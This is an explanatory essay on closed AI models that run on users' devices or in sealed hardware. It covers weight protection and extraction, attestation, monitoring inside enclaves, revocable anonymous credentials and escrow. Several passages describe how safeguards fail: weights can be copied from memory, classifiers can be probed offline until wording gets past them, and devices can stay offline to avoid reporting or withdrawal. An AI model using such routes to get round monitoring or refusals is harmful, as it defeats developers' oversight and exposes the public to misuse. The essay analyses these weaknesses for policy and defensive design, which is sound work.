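System prompts should be more open than they are. A determined user can often get a model to reveal its prompt, so secrecy is already a weak safeguard. Publishing prompts would also expose instructions that serve the deployer at the user's expense. If a pharmacy chain told its assistant to recommend the chain's own brand of painkiller, a nurse using it could read that instruction.

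## What control does a closed model on the user's own device give?

A developer that hosts a model can read, filter or refuse every request. If the model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, her requests need not leave the device, and the model can work without an internet connection. The developer can still try to keep the weights secret.

### How a developer ships a model without publishing it

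The method usually combines several of these measures:

- Compression. Training typically produces weights of 16 bits each. The developer rounds them to four bits or even two, so that the model fits in the device's memory. This saves space but hides nothing.
- Encrypted storage. The model file is unreadable until the device decrypts it to run it.
- Keys held in hardware. The decryption key sits in a protected part of the chip that ordinary software can't read, so a copy of the file is useless on another machine.
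- An interface. Apps send a prompt to the operating system and get an answer back, without ever opening the model file.
- A licence. The terms forbid users to extract or modify the weights, which lets the developer sue someone who gets past the technical measures.

On Apple devices, apps use the built-in model through the Foundation Models framework, which Apple (2025) introduced for developers. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano. Apps request the model from AICore instead of carrying their own copy, as the software company NineTwoThree explains. Apple's account of its 2026 models describes how Apple compresses them but not how it protects the weights, so outsiders can't tell from it which of the other measures Apple uses.

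### Apple's models and Gemini Nano

Apple's 2025 on-device model had about 3 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they would fill 6 gigabytes, a lot for a phone that also has to run apps. Apple stores them at two bits each, which takes about 0.75 gigabytes. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) attributes this reduction to quantisation-aware training, in which the model trains with rounded weights and so learns to work despite the rounding.

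*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple built its 2026 models with Google, distilling them from Gemini models, and planned to release them in autumn 2026. The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, again has 3 billion weights. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion and needs one of Apple's most capable chips.

Even at two bits each, 20 billion weights would take 5 gigabytes, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only part of it into working memory. A small section of the network reads the prompt and selects the experts (groups of weights) that suit it. The device combines these with the weights that every request uses to form a working model of 1 to 4 billion weights. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models choose new experts for each token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Core Advanced changes its selection only occasionally.

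Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to the 2025 model's on 45.6% of text prompts and preferred the older model's on 23.3%. Apple ran this comparison itself, and the results don't show how Core would do against the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Apple sends complex reasoning and agentic tasks to its largest model, which runs on servers, so it evidently doesn't expect the phone to handle everything.

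Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 have its third version. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes two editions of the fourth, Fast for quick responses and Full for better answers. Google says the new model is up to four times faster than the last and uses up to 60% less battery. It still makes elementary mistakes. In Android Authority's test of preview versions, Nano 4 Full counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly only when the tester capitalised the R.

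Nano 4 is an unusual closed model because Google built it on Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) calls Gemma 4 an open model. By hiding Nano 4's weights, Google protects whatever it changed afterwards, but it can't keep the underlying abilities from anyone.

### How large a model fits on a laptop?

The memory a model needs is the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For a model with 120 billion weights at four bits each:

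120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 gigabytes

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion weights, takes up 63 gigabytes of memory. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, the operating system and other programs, so a 64-gigabyte laptop is too small, but 128 gigabytes leaves plenty of room.

Speed depends on how fast the chip can read the weights. If a model uses all 60 gigabytes of its weights for every token and the chip reads 300 gigabytes a second, the model can produce at most five tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this limit by using only some of their weights for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion weights per token and produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on a MacBook whose memory runs at 546 gigabytes a second.

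Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip for this purpose, RTX Spark, in May 2026. It supports up to 128 gigabytes of memory at up to 300 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia says it can run models with 120 billion weights. Microsoft began taking orders on October 7 for its Surface Laptop Ultra, which uses the chip, at $2,599 and up, with shipping due on October 16 (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark*). *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) lists laptops at prices up to $3,799, for a Dell. *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers for AI* (Endicott, 2026) reports that early reviewers praised the laptops' performance with local AI.

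Buyers still need to check the memory, because 128 gigabytes is the maximum and a cheaper configuration may not hold a model of that size. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) says the best versions of such machines are built around 128 gigabytes. Nvidia also advertises conversations of up to a million tokens, which may be possible but are unlikely to be fast. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that on a 128-gigabyte MacBook, which reads memory about twice as quickly, generation slowed by 30 to 50% past about 10,000 tokens and the larger models became marginal past 64,000.

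RTX Spark laptops can run open-weight models of the user's choice, so buying such a laptop doesn't commit her to a closed model. But they also show that a developer could now ship a fairly large closed model to consumers, if it were willing to put the weights on their machines.

### How far behind are local models?

The best evidence comes from open-weight models small enough for consumer hardware, since outsiders can test them. A closed model of the same size might do somewhat better or worse.

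In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming graphics card matched the best hosted models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. Its later figures fit that range. On its index of general ability, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from February 2026 scored 144.9 and OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, with overlapping margins of error.

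More recent scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the large open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the company's index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Two months after GLM-5.2, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 52, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, which put it about five months behind the hosted frontier. In November it was still almost level with the best open model of its size in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, so by early December the gap had grown to about nine months. Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 14 gigabytes at four bits per weight. A laptop with 128 gigabytes can hold larger models, which might shorten the gap a little.

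A reasonable estimate is thus that a well-equipped laptop is currently six months to a year behind. Phones run models several times smaller, so they must be further behind.

Despite these overall scores, small models can be weak on factual knowledge. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B matched a version of GPT-5 on the general index but scored −42 on a test of factual knowledge and made-up answers, against −10 for GPT-5 (Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026)). A small model has less room to store facts, and reasoning for longer doesn't supply them. Small models may also need more reasoning to reach the same answer. Qwen3.8-27B used nearly four times as many tokens per task as the median for its class, which means a longer wait on a laptop.

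Many requests don't need the best model, though. *Intelligence per Watt*, a 2025 study by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues, compared local and hosted models on everyday chat and reasoning questions. According to Tunguz's summary in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (2026), the best local model equalled or beat a hosted frontier model on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Tunguz's headline figure of 89% requires choosing the most suitable of several local models for each query, so it overstates what someone with a single model would get. Everyday questions also don't test the long agentic tasks where hosted models have improved most.

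### What the user gains and what the vendor still decides

A local model works on a plane or during an outage. The user pays nothing per request, but the computer is expensive. A $2,599 computer costs as much as 13 months of a $200 monthly subscription, or almost 11 years of a $20 one. The user can also ask about her health or a legal dispute without sending the question to anyone. That privacy depends on the software around the model, because an app can still upload what she types, and a phone may pass harder requests to a server.

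A closed model on the user's own device keeps running if the developer's servers go offline, unless it needs permission from those servers. For someone worried about losing access, this is the most valuable benefit of having the model on their device.

Suppose a developer ships a model that must renew its licence online every 30 days. The developer can withdraw a dangerous model by refusing renewals, and every copy that obeys the check will stop within 30 days. The same will happen if the company goes bankrupt and renewals end. If renewal dates were spread evenly, an 18-day halt in renewals, the length of Fable 5's suspension, would leave 40% of devices working throughout, and the rest would stop partway. A shorter renewal period would let the developer withdraw the model faster but give users less protection. With no check, users could keep the model indefinitely, and the developer could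 not reliably withdraw it.

The vendor usually controls several other things:

- Updates. An operating-system update can replace the model. Chou and Chang promise that apps written for Gemma 4 will automatically work with Gemini Nano 4, but the new model may answer differently. A user who refuses the update to keep the old model may also miss security fixes.
- Permissions. The operating system decides which files and apps an AI agent can reach, and what it must ask before doing.
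- Terms. The licence may limit what she can use the model for, even though nobody is watching.
- Availability. The vendor can stop offering the model on older devices or in some countries.

Stanger objects that a vendor can still control an agent running on a user's own machine if the vendor sets the agent's permissions and can change them later. Running the agent locally need not give the user power over it, because such an agent follows the company's instructions over the user's. She cites Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales's worry about software that reads three thousand pages for someone who sees none of them. If the agent favours certain sources, running it locally won't reveal that.

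She is right about the permissions. The user of a local closed model also can't inspect its training, retrain it freely or take it to another vendor. But she understates the gain in privacy, because a company that never receives a conversation can't sell it, lose it in a breach or hand it to a court. Her objection is also weaker for RTX Spark owners who install an open model and choose their own agent, since they can then set many of the permissions themselves.

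Some vendor control also protects the user. Microsoft is promoting Windows 11's ability to contain agents, which could limit the damage when a malicious web page manipulates one. The user needs to be able to see the vendor's limits and change those that protect only the vendor's business.

### Can people extract the weights?

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but they must be decrypted for the chip to calculate an answer. Someone who controls the device can try to copy them from memory at that moment.

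Security researchers have found that many mobile apps shipped their AI models without encryption. When apps did encrypt their models, researchers could often recover them from the app's memory while it ran. These studies mostly covered small models inside individual apps. A model protected by the operating system should be harder to extract, but it is also a more valuable target.

The developer has to protect the weights on every device, because an attacker who extracts them from just one can post them online for anyone to download. The model would then in effect be open-weight, without the developer's consent.

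Researchers have proposed several protections:

- Running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the device can't read. These areas have often had too little memory or speed for a whole language model.
- Protecting only the most important layers this way and leaving the rest outside. This is faster, but attackers can sometimes rebuild the hidden layers by training replacements.
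- Scrambling the weights, so that they give useful answers only in combination with a secret inside the hardware.
- Watermarking each copy, so that the developer can trace a leak. This may deter a thief, but it doesn't bring the weights back.

An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without extracting its weights, by training another model on its outputs (distillation). A hosted service can limit the number of queries per account and look for suspicious patterns. A local model on one laptop can run continuously, producing over 4 million tokens a day at 50 tokens a second, and the developer may never know.

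### Which safeguards survive on the device?

| Safeguard | On a closed local model |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive while the weights stay protected, but attackers can try jailbreaks without limit |
| Classifiers | Can ship with the model, though they use memory and someone who controls the device may disable them |
| Monitoring across sessions and accounts | Mostly lost, unless the device reports on its user |
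| Identity checks and tiered access | Possible before download or activation, but the developer can't see who uses the device afterwards |
| Suspension of accounts | Stops updates and online features, and stops the model only if it needs a renewed licence |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Works on devices that connect and obey, so an attacker can stay offline with the old version |
| Custody of the weights | Weakened, because every device holds a copy |

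Refusals and classifiers are the easiest safeguards to keep when a model runs on the user's device. Apple, for instance, uses separate guardrail models for different languages. But a user can test a classifier on her own device until she finds wording that gets past it, without risking her account as she would on a server.

Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to keep without giving up the main benefit of a local model. The device could scan conversations itself and report only serious cases, but it would then be reporting its own owner, sometimes by mistake. An attacker could also avoid being reported by disconnecting the device from the internet.

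A closed local model therefore keeps more safeguards than open weights and fewer than hosting. Most people will never try to break the encryption, so the refusals and filters will keep working for them. But a capable attacker may get nearly everything he would have if the weights were published.

### Why the acceptable risk depends on the model

Losing these safeguards matters little if the model can't do much harm. A phone model that can summarise messages but makes basic errors, such as miscounting letters, is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Its privacy and offline use are worth the loss of monitoring.

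A stronger model needs more caution. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. In another test, GLM-5.3 built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Models of this kind are still too big for a laptop. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights, which take up about 377 gigabytes at four bits each. But if small models keep improving at their recent pace, consumer hardware may soon run models with similar abilities.

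A developer might argue that shipping a closed model adds no risk if people can already download an equally capable open one. This argument is good in the case of Gemini Nano 4, because Gemma 4 is public. It is weaker when the closed model is better at something dangerous, even if the two models have similar overall scores. The developer should compare the models on the specific abilities it is worried about, such as writing exploits or planning laboratory work.

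A developer can also split requests between the device and a server. The device could handle ordinary requests with a model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge, while vetted users reach the full model on the server. The developer might create the device model by removing a module, as in the GRAM experiments. Apple already splits requests between device and server, though mainly by difficulty. The user would keep most of her privacy and offline use, and the developer could still monitor the requests where misuse could be catastrophic.

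The developer should also require stronger evidence of safety before putting a model on people's devices than before hosting it. If it has misjudged a model, it can withdraw a hosted one the same day, as Anthropic did in June, but it may be unable to reach the local copies it most needs to disable.

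## Can sealed hardware protect both the user's data and the weights?

When a phone passes a hard request to a server, the user loses the privacy of running the model herself. The server has to decrypt her request to answer it, and whoever controls the server could copy it then. Confidential computing uses hardware to seal off a running program from the machine's owner. The same seal can hide a developer's weights from a customer who owns the machine.

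### How a device checks a server before sending anything

1. The server's processor sets aside part of its memory for one program and encrypts it. The operating system and the administrators outside this area, known as an enclave, can't read what is inside.
2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the code.
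3. The chip signs the hash with a private key that its manufacturer built in. The signed statement, or attestation, also contains a public key created inside the enclave.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the device encrypts the request with the enclave's public key. Only the program inside can decrypt it.

The attestation also has to be fresh. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system for running AI on private messages and found that the attestations had contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and reused them indefinitely. If the device sends a new random number each time and the chip has to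 sign it, an old attestation no longer works.

A small journal app called solstone performs these checks on the user's own computer. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the app requests signed evidence about the processor, the software the machine booted and the graphics chip, and rejects processors whose firmware is too old. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

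### What the signature proves

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe or that the model gives good answers. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a hash of the software means little until someone ties it to an audit. Many services therefore publish their hashes in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit without being noticed. The log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, but it stops an operator from running a malicious version and hiding it afterwards.

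An attested program can contain a back door. *Is private inference real yet?*, a comparison of services that run other developers' models, found in May 2026 that one group of models offered by RedPill ran on development software that let the operator log in. The login was part of the measured code, so the attestation was genuine, and no check on the user's device could have fixed this.

Users also have to trust the company that made the chip. The cryptographic alternatives are, in principle, to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout or to split a calculation among companies so that none of them sees the data. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, explains why neither method is practical yet. They can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions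 to billions of times more computation.

### Apple, Google and NEAR AI compared

The table draws on Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the NCC Group audit and the comparison that criticised RedPill.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | NEAR AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Apple's own | Google's Gemini | Other developers' |
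| What it keeps | No user data after the answer; only logs and metrics specified in advance can leave | No user data after the session; anonymous statistics can leave | No private data between requests |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone can download it, within 90 days of its entry in the log | At launch, Google and auditors it admitted; others could see only the hashes | Anyone can see on a public blockchain when the configuration changes |
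| What outsiders found | A flaw that could leak sensitive information | Eleven weaknesses, none rated high or critical | Better safeguards against hidden changes than RedPill |

Apple and Google both try to stop their own staff from singling out a user. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's devices also encrypt each request for only a few servers, and the system that chooses those servers has no information about who sent the request. Someone who broke into one server would see a small, arbitrary sample of requests.

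The two systems differed more in how they verified servers. An iPhone checks the attestation itself and sends data only to servers running publicly logged software. When Google launched its service in November 2025, the phone relied on Google's internal systems to check most of the servers. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gave strong protection against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still extract users' data.

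Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on that audit and its public summary. They rated three weaknesses medium, four low and four informational. One medium weakness was that someone watching the timing of requests might link a request to a user, though heavy traffic makes this difficult. The audit didn't cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based security platform, and the auditors sometimes had to rely on Google's description of how its internal tools worked.

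Google has since opened the system further. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Google also plans to store encrypted memories on its servers, with the keys held only on users' devices. A user could then have a long-running assistant without giving Google a readable history.

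Ernst & Young audits how Apple sets up and protects its servers, and Apple publishes a new report every quarter, but the auditors give no assurance about the AI services themselves. Outside researchers also check Apple's systems, and one found a flaw that could let a well-placed attacker on the network leak sensitive information. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) recorded the flaw in May. Apple paid the researcher $150,000, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. The flaw shows that a carefully designed system can still leak, but a company that pays people to look for flaws is more likely to hear about them before criminals do.

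In June 2026 Apple began extending its service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Google owns the buildings and the machines, but Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires attestations that rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless chipmaker could not defeat the check alone. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

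### Costs and hardware weaknesses

Sealing a model slows it only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% on Nvidia's H100 chip for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the graphics chip. A 2025 study by Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found that the same chip lost 4 to 8% of its throughput. At a 7% loss, a provider that needed 100 chips without sealing would need about 108 with it. Google says the slowdown is close to zero on its TPU 8tx, a chip system announced in November 2026 that protects both data and weights during processing (Williams, 2026, *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*).

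Engineering difficulties may matter more. Apple removed remote logins and general-purpose logging from its servers, so its engineers have fewer ways to investigate a fault.

In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to get past the memory protections of Intel and AMD chips. Some teams obtained keys used to sign attestations, which could let an unprotected machine pass as a sealed one. Chipmakers generally exclude such physical attacks from their security guarantees.

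Software and firmware flaws have continued to appear. Google Cloud's *release notes* list one in Intel's confidential computing firmware in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's in April. In November, Google told customers to patch three flaws in AMD's Turin processors that could expose one program's data to another, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Such a leak is different from an operator breaking into an enclave. But TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the TPU 8tx also relies on Turin processors, so customers have reason to ask whether its machines have the patches.

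Attestation helps with flaws that a manufacturer can fix, because the user's device can reject servers without the latest firmware. Against physical attacks, the best defences are locks, guards and tamper detection, so security depends heavily on who houses the server.

### Closed weights on the customer's premises

A bank might want to run a leading closed model in its own data centre so that its records never leave. The developer can then use attestation in the opposite direction, to check the bank's machine. It delivers the weights encrypted, and the machine sends an attestation to the developer's key server. If the attestation shows that the hardware is genuine and the software is approved, the server releases the decryption key into the enclave. The bank can use the model but can't copy the weights or remove the classifiers that run beside it.

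Google has the clearest commercial offer among the frontier developers. In August 2025 it made Gemini generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in customers' own data centres. Customers get the model as part of a system that Google designs and updates, which uses confidential computing to protect both the data and the weights. One version is air-gapped, with no connection to Google or the internet, so Google can't monitor its use and any logs stay with the customer.

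OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly sold hosted access, through their own services or through cloud companies. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Few customers can match the laboratory's physical security. Also in 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for sealing both weights and user data, but publishing the design did not make it available to customers. The smaller developers Cohere and Mistral also sell private deployments.

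Sealed hardware mainly gives the customer privacy and protection from outages. She can also count on continued access if the key doesn't expire, and the same condition applies to a licence for a model on a personal device. A customer with an air-gapped machine and a key that never expires can keep running the same version even after the developer discovers a dangerous flaw in it.

The physical attacks of 2025 matter most here, because the seal has to keep out someone who has the machine and plenty of time. A contract and the threat of a lawsuit will deter a bank, but not a foreign intelligence service that buys a server through a front company. As with models on personal devices, one theft is enough to put the weights online. Developers can reasonably place a moderately capable model with many customers, but should reserve the most dangerous ones for customers they have vetted and whose buildings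 they can inspect.

### Proving which model answered

A hosted service can change its model without telling anyone, as ChatGPT users found in September 2025. Attestation could make such changes visible. The enclave would hash the weights as well as the code, and the developer would publish the correct hash for each version. When a user asks for version 5.1, her software would check that the attested hash matches the published one, and the enclave would sign the answer with a key that appears in the same attestation. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model, the hashes would differ. The developer can publish the hash safely because it reveals nothing useful about the weights.

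The proof covers only what the enclave measures. A provider could keep the same weights but change the system prompt, which might alter the answers just as much, so the attestation needs to cover the prompt and settings too. A legitimate change, such as compressing the weights to save memory, also produces a new hash, which the provider would have to explain. Attestation can prove that a model has changed, but it doesn't restore the old one.

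The method becomes more useful when the hash refers to a model that outsiders have tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside an enclave, so that users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way in August 2026, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). The setup hid the weights from the testers and the confidential questions from Google. Google DeepMind (2026) lists Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined among its partners. The test was an advance on an earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used an open model as a stand-in (OpenMined, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). But it involved a small, older model, and testing a model is much easier than attesting every answer that a service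 gives to the public.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a broader system for checking whole data centres. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, operators commit to records of what their chips computed, and inspectors recheck a random sample. The records could show that a data centre ran only approved models, and which hardware performed each calculation. The system is designed for governments that distrust one another, but a regulator could use the same evidence to check a provider's promises to its customers.

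### OpenMined's proposal for shared control

An enclave runs only the program it was given, so that program can require permission before running a model. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, OpenMined's 2024 comments to the US government, describes how this could divide control of a closed model.

In OpenMined's main example, a company loads its model into an enclave and shares control with a national regulator and an ethics committee. The enclave allows a use only if at least two of the three approve. The regulator and the committee can therefore let a university study the model over the company's objection, or stop the company from selling it for a purpose they both reject. OpenMined also imagines thousands of participants sharing control, with a use going ahead once a chosen percentage agree. If any two people out of millions could approve a use, the model would feel almost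 open, although nobody could download it.

Of the arrangements considered so far, this one goes furthest towards giving outsiders power over a closed model, but it has three problems. First, people can't vote on each prompt, so they would have to approve kinds of use in advance and leave software to decide which requests qualify. Second, the company that trained the model can ignore the vote and run the model elsewhere unless it gives up every unsealed copy. Third, a majority can authorise something dangerous. Under the two-of-three rule, a government agency and a compliant committee could approve a military use over the developer's objection.

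OpenMined acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had built the complete system, but thought it could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years. The Gemini test used some of the same technology but didn't put the model's ordinary use under shared control.

### Private processing also hides misuse

Sealed hardware that keeps employees from reading a patient's questions about her illness also keeps them from reading a criminal's questions about malware. Anthropic stores Fable 5's traffic for 30 days to look for patterns across sessions. That kind of monitoring is impossible on a service that erases each request and can't tell whether two requests came from the same person.

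Some checks can move inside the enclave. MIRI argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that preventing misuse may not require anyone to read users' chats if every request must pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. Google's Private AI Compute already does part of this by sending each answer through a sealed filter that checks it against company policy before the user sees it.

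A sealed classifier can block a single dangerous request about as well as an ordinary one. It is much worse at detecting a campaign that splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over many accounts. The developer also can't read the requests the classifier got wrong, which makes it harder to improve. Aggregate statistics can help a little. Google has a method that uses a language model to analyse users' data inside an enclave and releases only totals that meet set conditions for anonymity. A developer could use this method to learn that a new jailbreak is spreading without learning who is using it.

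Publishing all the software would also let attackers test wordings against the classifier offline, as they can with a model on their own device. A developer could publish the code that decides what leaves the enclave but let only auditors see the classifier's weights. Users would still see the classifier's hash, so they would know when the classifier changed.

### Reporting only the flagged cases

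The enclave could also send a conversation to human reviewers when a classifier rates it as almost certainly dangerous. The reporting code would be public and attested, so users could verify that nothing else leaves the enclave. But malicious requests are so rare that the classifier would have to be extremely accurate. If 100 of every million requests are malicious, even a classifier that catches them all and wrongly flags only one harmless request in 10,000 would be wrong in about half of its reports. At a billion requests a day, it would send reviewers about 100,000 harmless conversations daily.

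The enclave would therefore have to report only the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons, and only after several strong signals. It could first report just the category and keep the conversation encrypted until two independent parties agreed to open it, much as in OpenMined's scheme. That would protect innocent users better, but the service could no longer promise that it keeps nothing. A government could also pressure the developer to add new categories, such as political speech. Attestation would reveal that the code had changed but wouldn't prevent it.

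### Credentials that are anonymous but revocable

Apple and Google already use anonymous tokens to limit how often each device can send requests. The tokens rely on blind signatures. In simplified form, the user's device picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the provider

m × rᵉ

where e is part of the provider's public key. The provider checks that the device is genuine and hasn't asked for too many tokens, then signs by raising this number to its secret power d. The two powers cancel for r, leaving

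mᵈ × r

All of these calculations use remainders after division by a large number. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The provider didn't see m when signing it, so when the device later uses the token, the provider can tell that it issued the token but not to whom.

This stops one device from flooding the service, but it doesn't let the provider suspend a user for misuse. If the sealed classifier detects a request for help with ransomware, nobody knows which device to deny further tokens.

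Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a provider ban the person behind a request without learning her name. Each request leaves a tag that looks random. When the classifier detects serious misuse, it adds the request's tag to a blocklist. To make another request, a user must prove, without revealing who she is, that none of the listed tags are hers. A credential could also certify a fact about the user, such as that she is a vetted penetration tester, so that a sealed service could offer different levels of access.

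These credentials work only if people can't easily get new ones, so someone has to check identities when issuing them. Appeals are also harder, because a user who contests a ban may have to reveal her identity and the conversation. If the classifier bans people automatically, its mistakes matter more. Neither Apple's nor Google's published design describes suspending people for what they ask, so this remains a proposal for consumer AI.

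### Which safeguards survive sealing?

| Safeguard | Sealed hosting alone | Sealed hosting with the additions | Sealed on the customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive | Survive | Survive while the seal holds |
| Classifiers | Lost if they run outside the seal | Survive inside it, for single requests | Can run inside it, but updates may depend on the customer |
| Monitoring across sessions and accounts | Lost | Partly replaced by statistics and reports of grave cases | Left to the customer, unless the contract requires reports |
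| Identity checks and tiered access | Possible at sign-up, but hard to connect to requests | Survive through anonymous credentials | The developer can vet the organisation but not each employee |
| Suspension of accounts | Lost for misuse that only the content reveals | Survives through revocable credentials | The developer can refuse to renew the key |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Survives | Survives | Survives only if the key expires or the machine stays connected |
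| Custody of the weights | Survives | Survives | Weakened by the customer's physical access |

Sealed hosting with a classifier inside is already practical for a phone assistant that summarises messages or finds photographs, because such an assistant can do little harm unmonitored. For a model that could help with a major cyberattack, the inability to connect requests is a serious problem, and the credentials that might partly solve it are unproven at that scale. Until they are proven, a developer could offer sealed processing for ordinary work and require monitoring for users who want the riskier capabilities.

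## Can escrow protect users if a provider fails or withdraws a model?

Sealed hardware protects a user's data only while somebody pays to run the servers. If the provider goes bankrupt or retires the model, the user loses access to it, even if their data stayed private. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software have long faced a similar risk, and some use escrow to guard against it. The supplier gives a third party a copy of what the customer would need, and the third party releases it to the customer if the supplier fails.

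### How software escrow works

Customers usually receive a program in a form that runs but is hard to read or repair without the source code, the version programmers write. Contreras (2022), in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, reprints a guide by the lawyer Heather Meeker to the usual escrow arrangement. The supplier, the customer and an escrow agent sign an agreement. The supplier gives the agent the source code and is supposed to deposit a new copy with each update. The agent releases the code if a condition in the agreement occurs. The customer typically pays the agent, because a supplier close to bankruptcy may not, and the agent may refuse to release anything while its fees are overdue.

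The parties bargain hardest over the release conditions. Suppliers rarely object to release if they go out of business. They resist it if they enter a reorganisation but keep operating, or if a customer says they have neglected maintenance. They also resist release if another company buys them, because that condition could deter potential buyers.

The customer also needs a licence to use the code. Meeker advises that the supplier grant this licence when it signs the contract, but allow the customer to use it only after the code is released from escrow. If the supplier merely promises to grant a licence later, the customer may have to ask a court to order it to do so, and courts are reluctant to make such orders.

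Escrow often works poorly in practice. Suppliers forget to update the deposit or document it poorly, and many customers have no engineers who could use it. Escrow agents also avoid legal risk, so if a supplier objects, they usually won't release the deposit until a court orders it. Customers ask for fast arbitration because a business whose payroll system has failed can't wait a year for a judgment.

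Checking the deposit in advance catches some of these problems. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, shows that the copy is undamaged, but not that the supplier deposited the right file or that the program works. To check those things, someone has to build the program from the deposit on a clean machine and compare it with the version the customer uses.

### What an AI deposit would have to contain

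Meeker thinks it is nearly impossible to capture a hosted service properly in escrow, and the leading AI models are hosted services. A new operator would need more than the weights.

| Item | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads | The model receives nonsense |
| Serving code, system prompts and settings | The model runs slowly, behaves differently or doesn't run |
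| Classifiers and their thresholds | The model runs without filters |
| Records of suspended and vetted accounts | Banned users can return, and vetted ones must apply again |
| Documentation and test results | New staff can't tell whether the model still works as it did |
| Specialised chips | The files sit on a disk |
| Engineers and safety staff | Nobody fixes faults or investigates misuse |

An agent can store the first six items. Somebody has to arrange the chips and the staff by contract before the emergency.

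The deposit also goes out of date quickly. A copy of Claude Fable 5 made at launch would have lacked the classifier that Anthropic added about three weeks later. A sensible check would be to restore the service from the deposit on separate machines after each major change, send the restored and live services the same few thousand prompts, and compare their answers and refusals.

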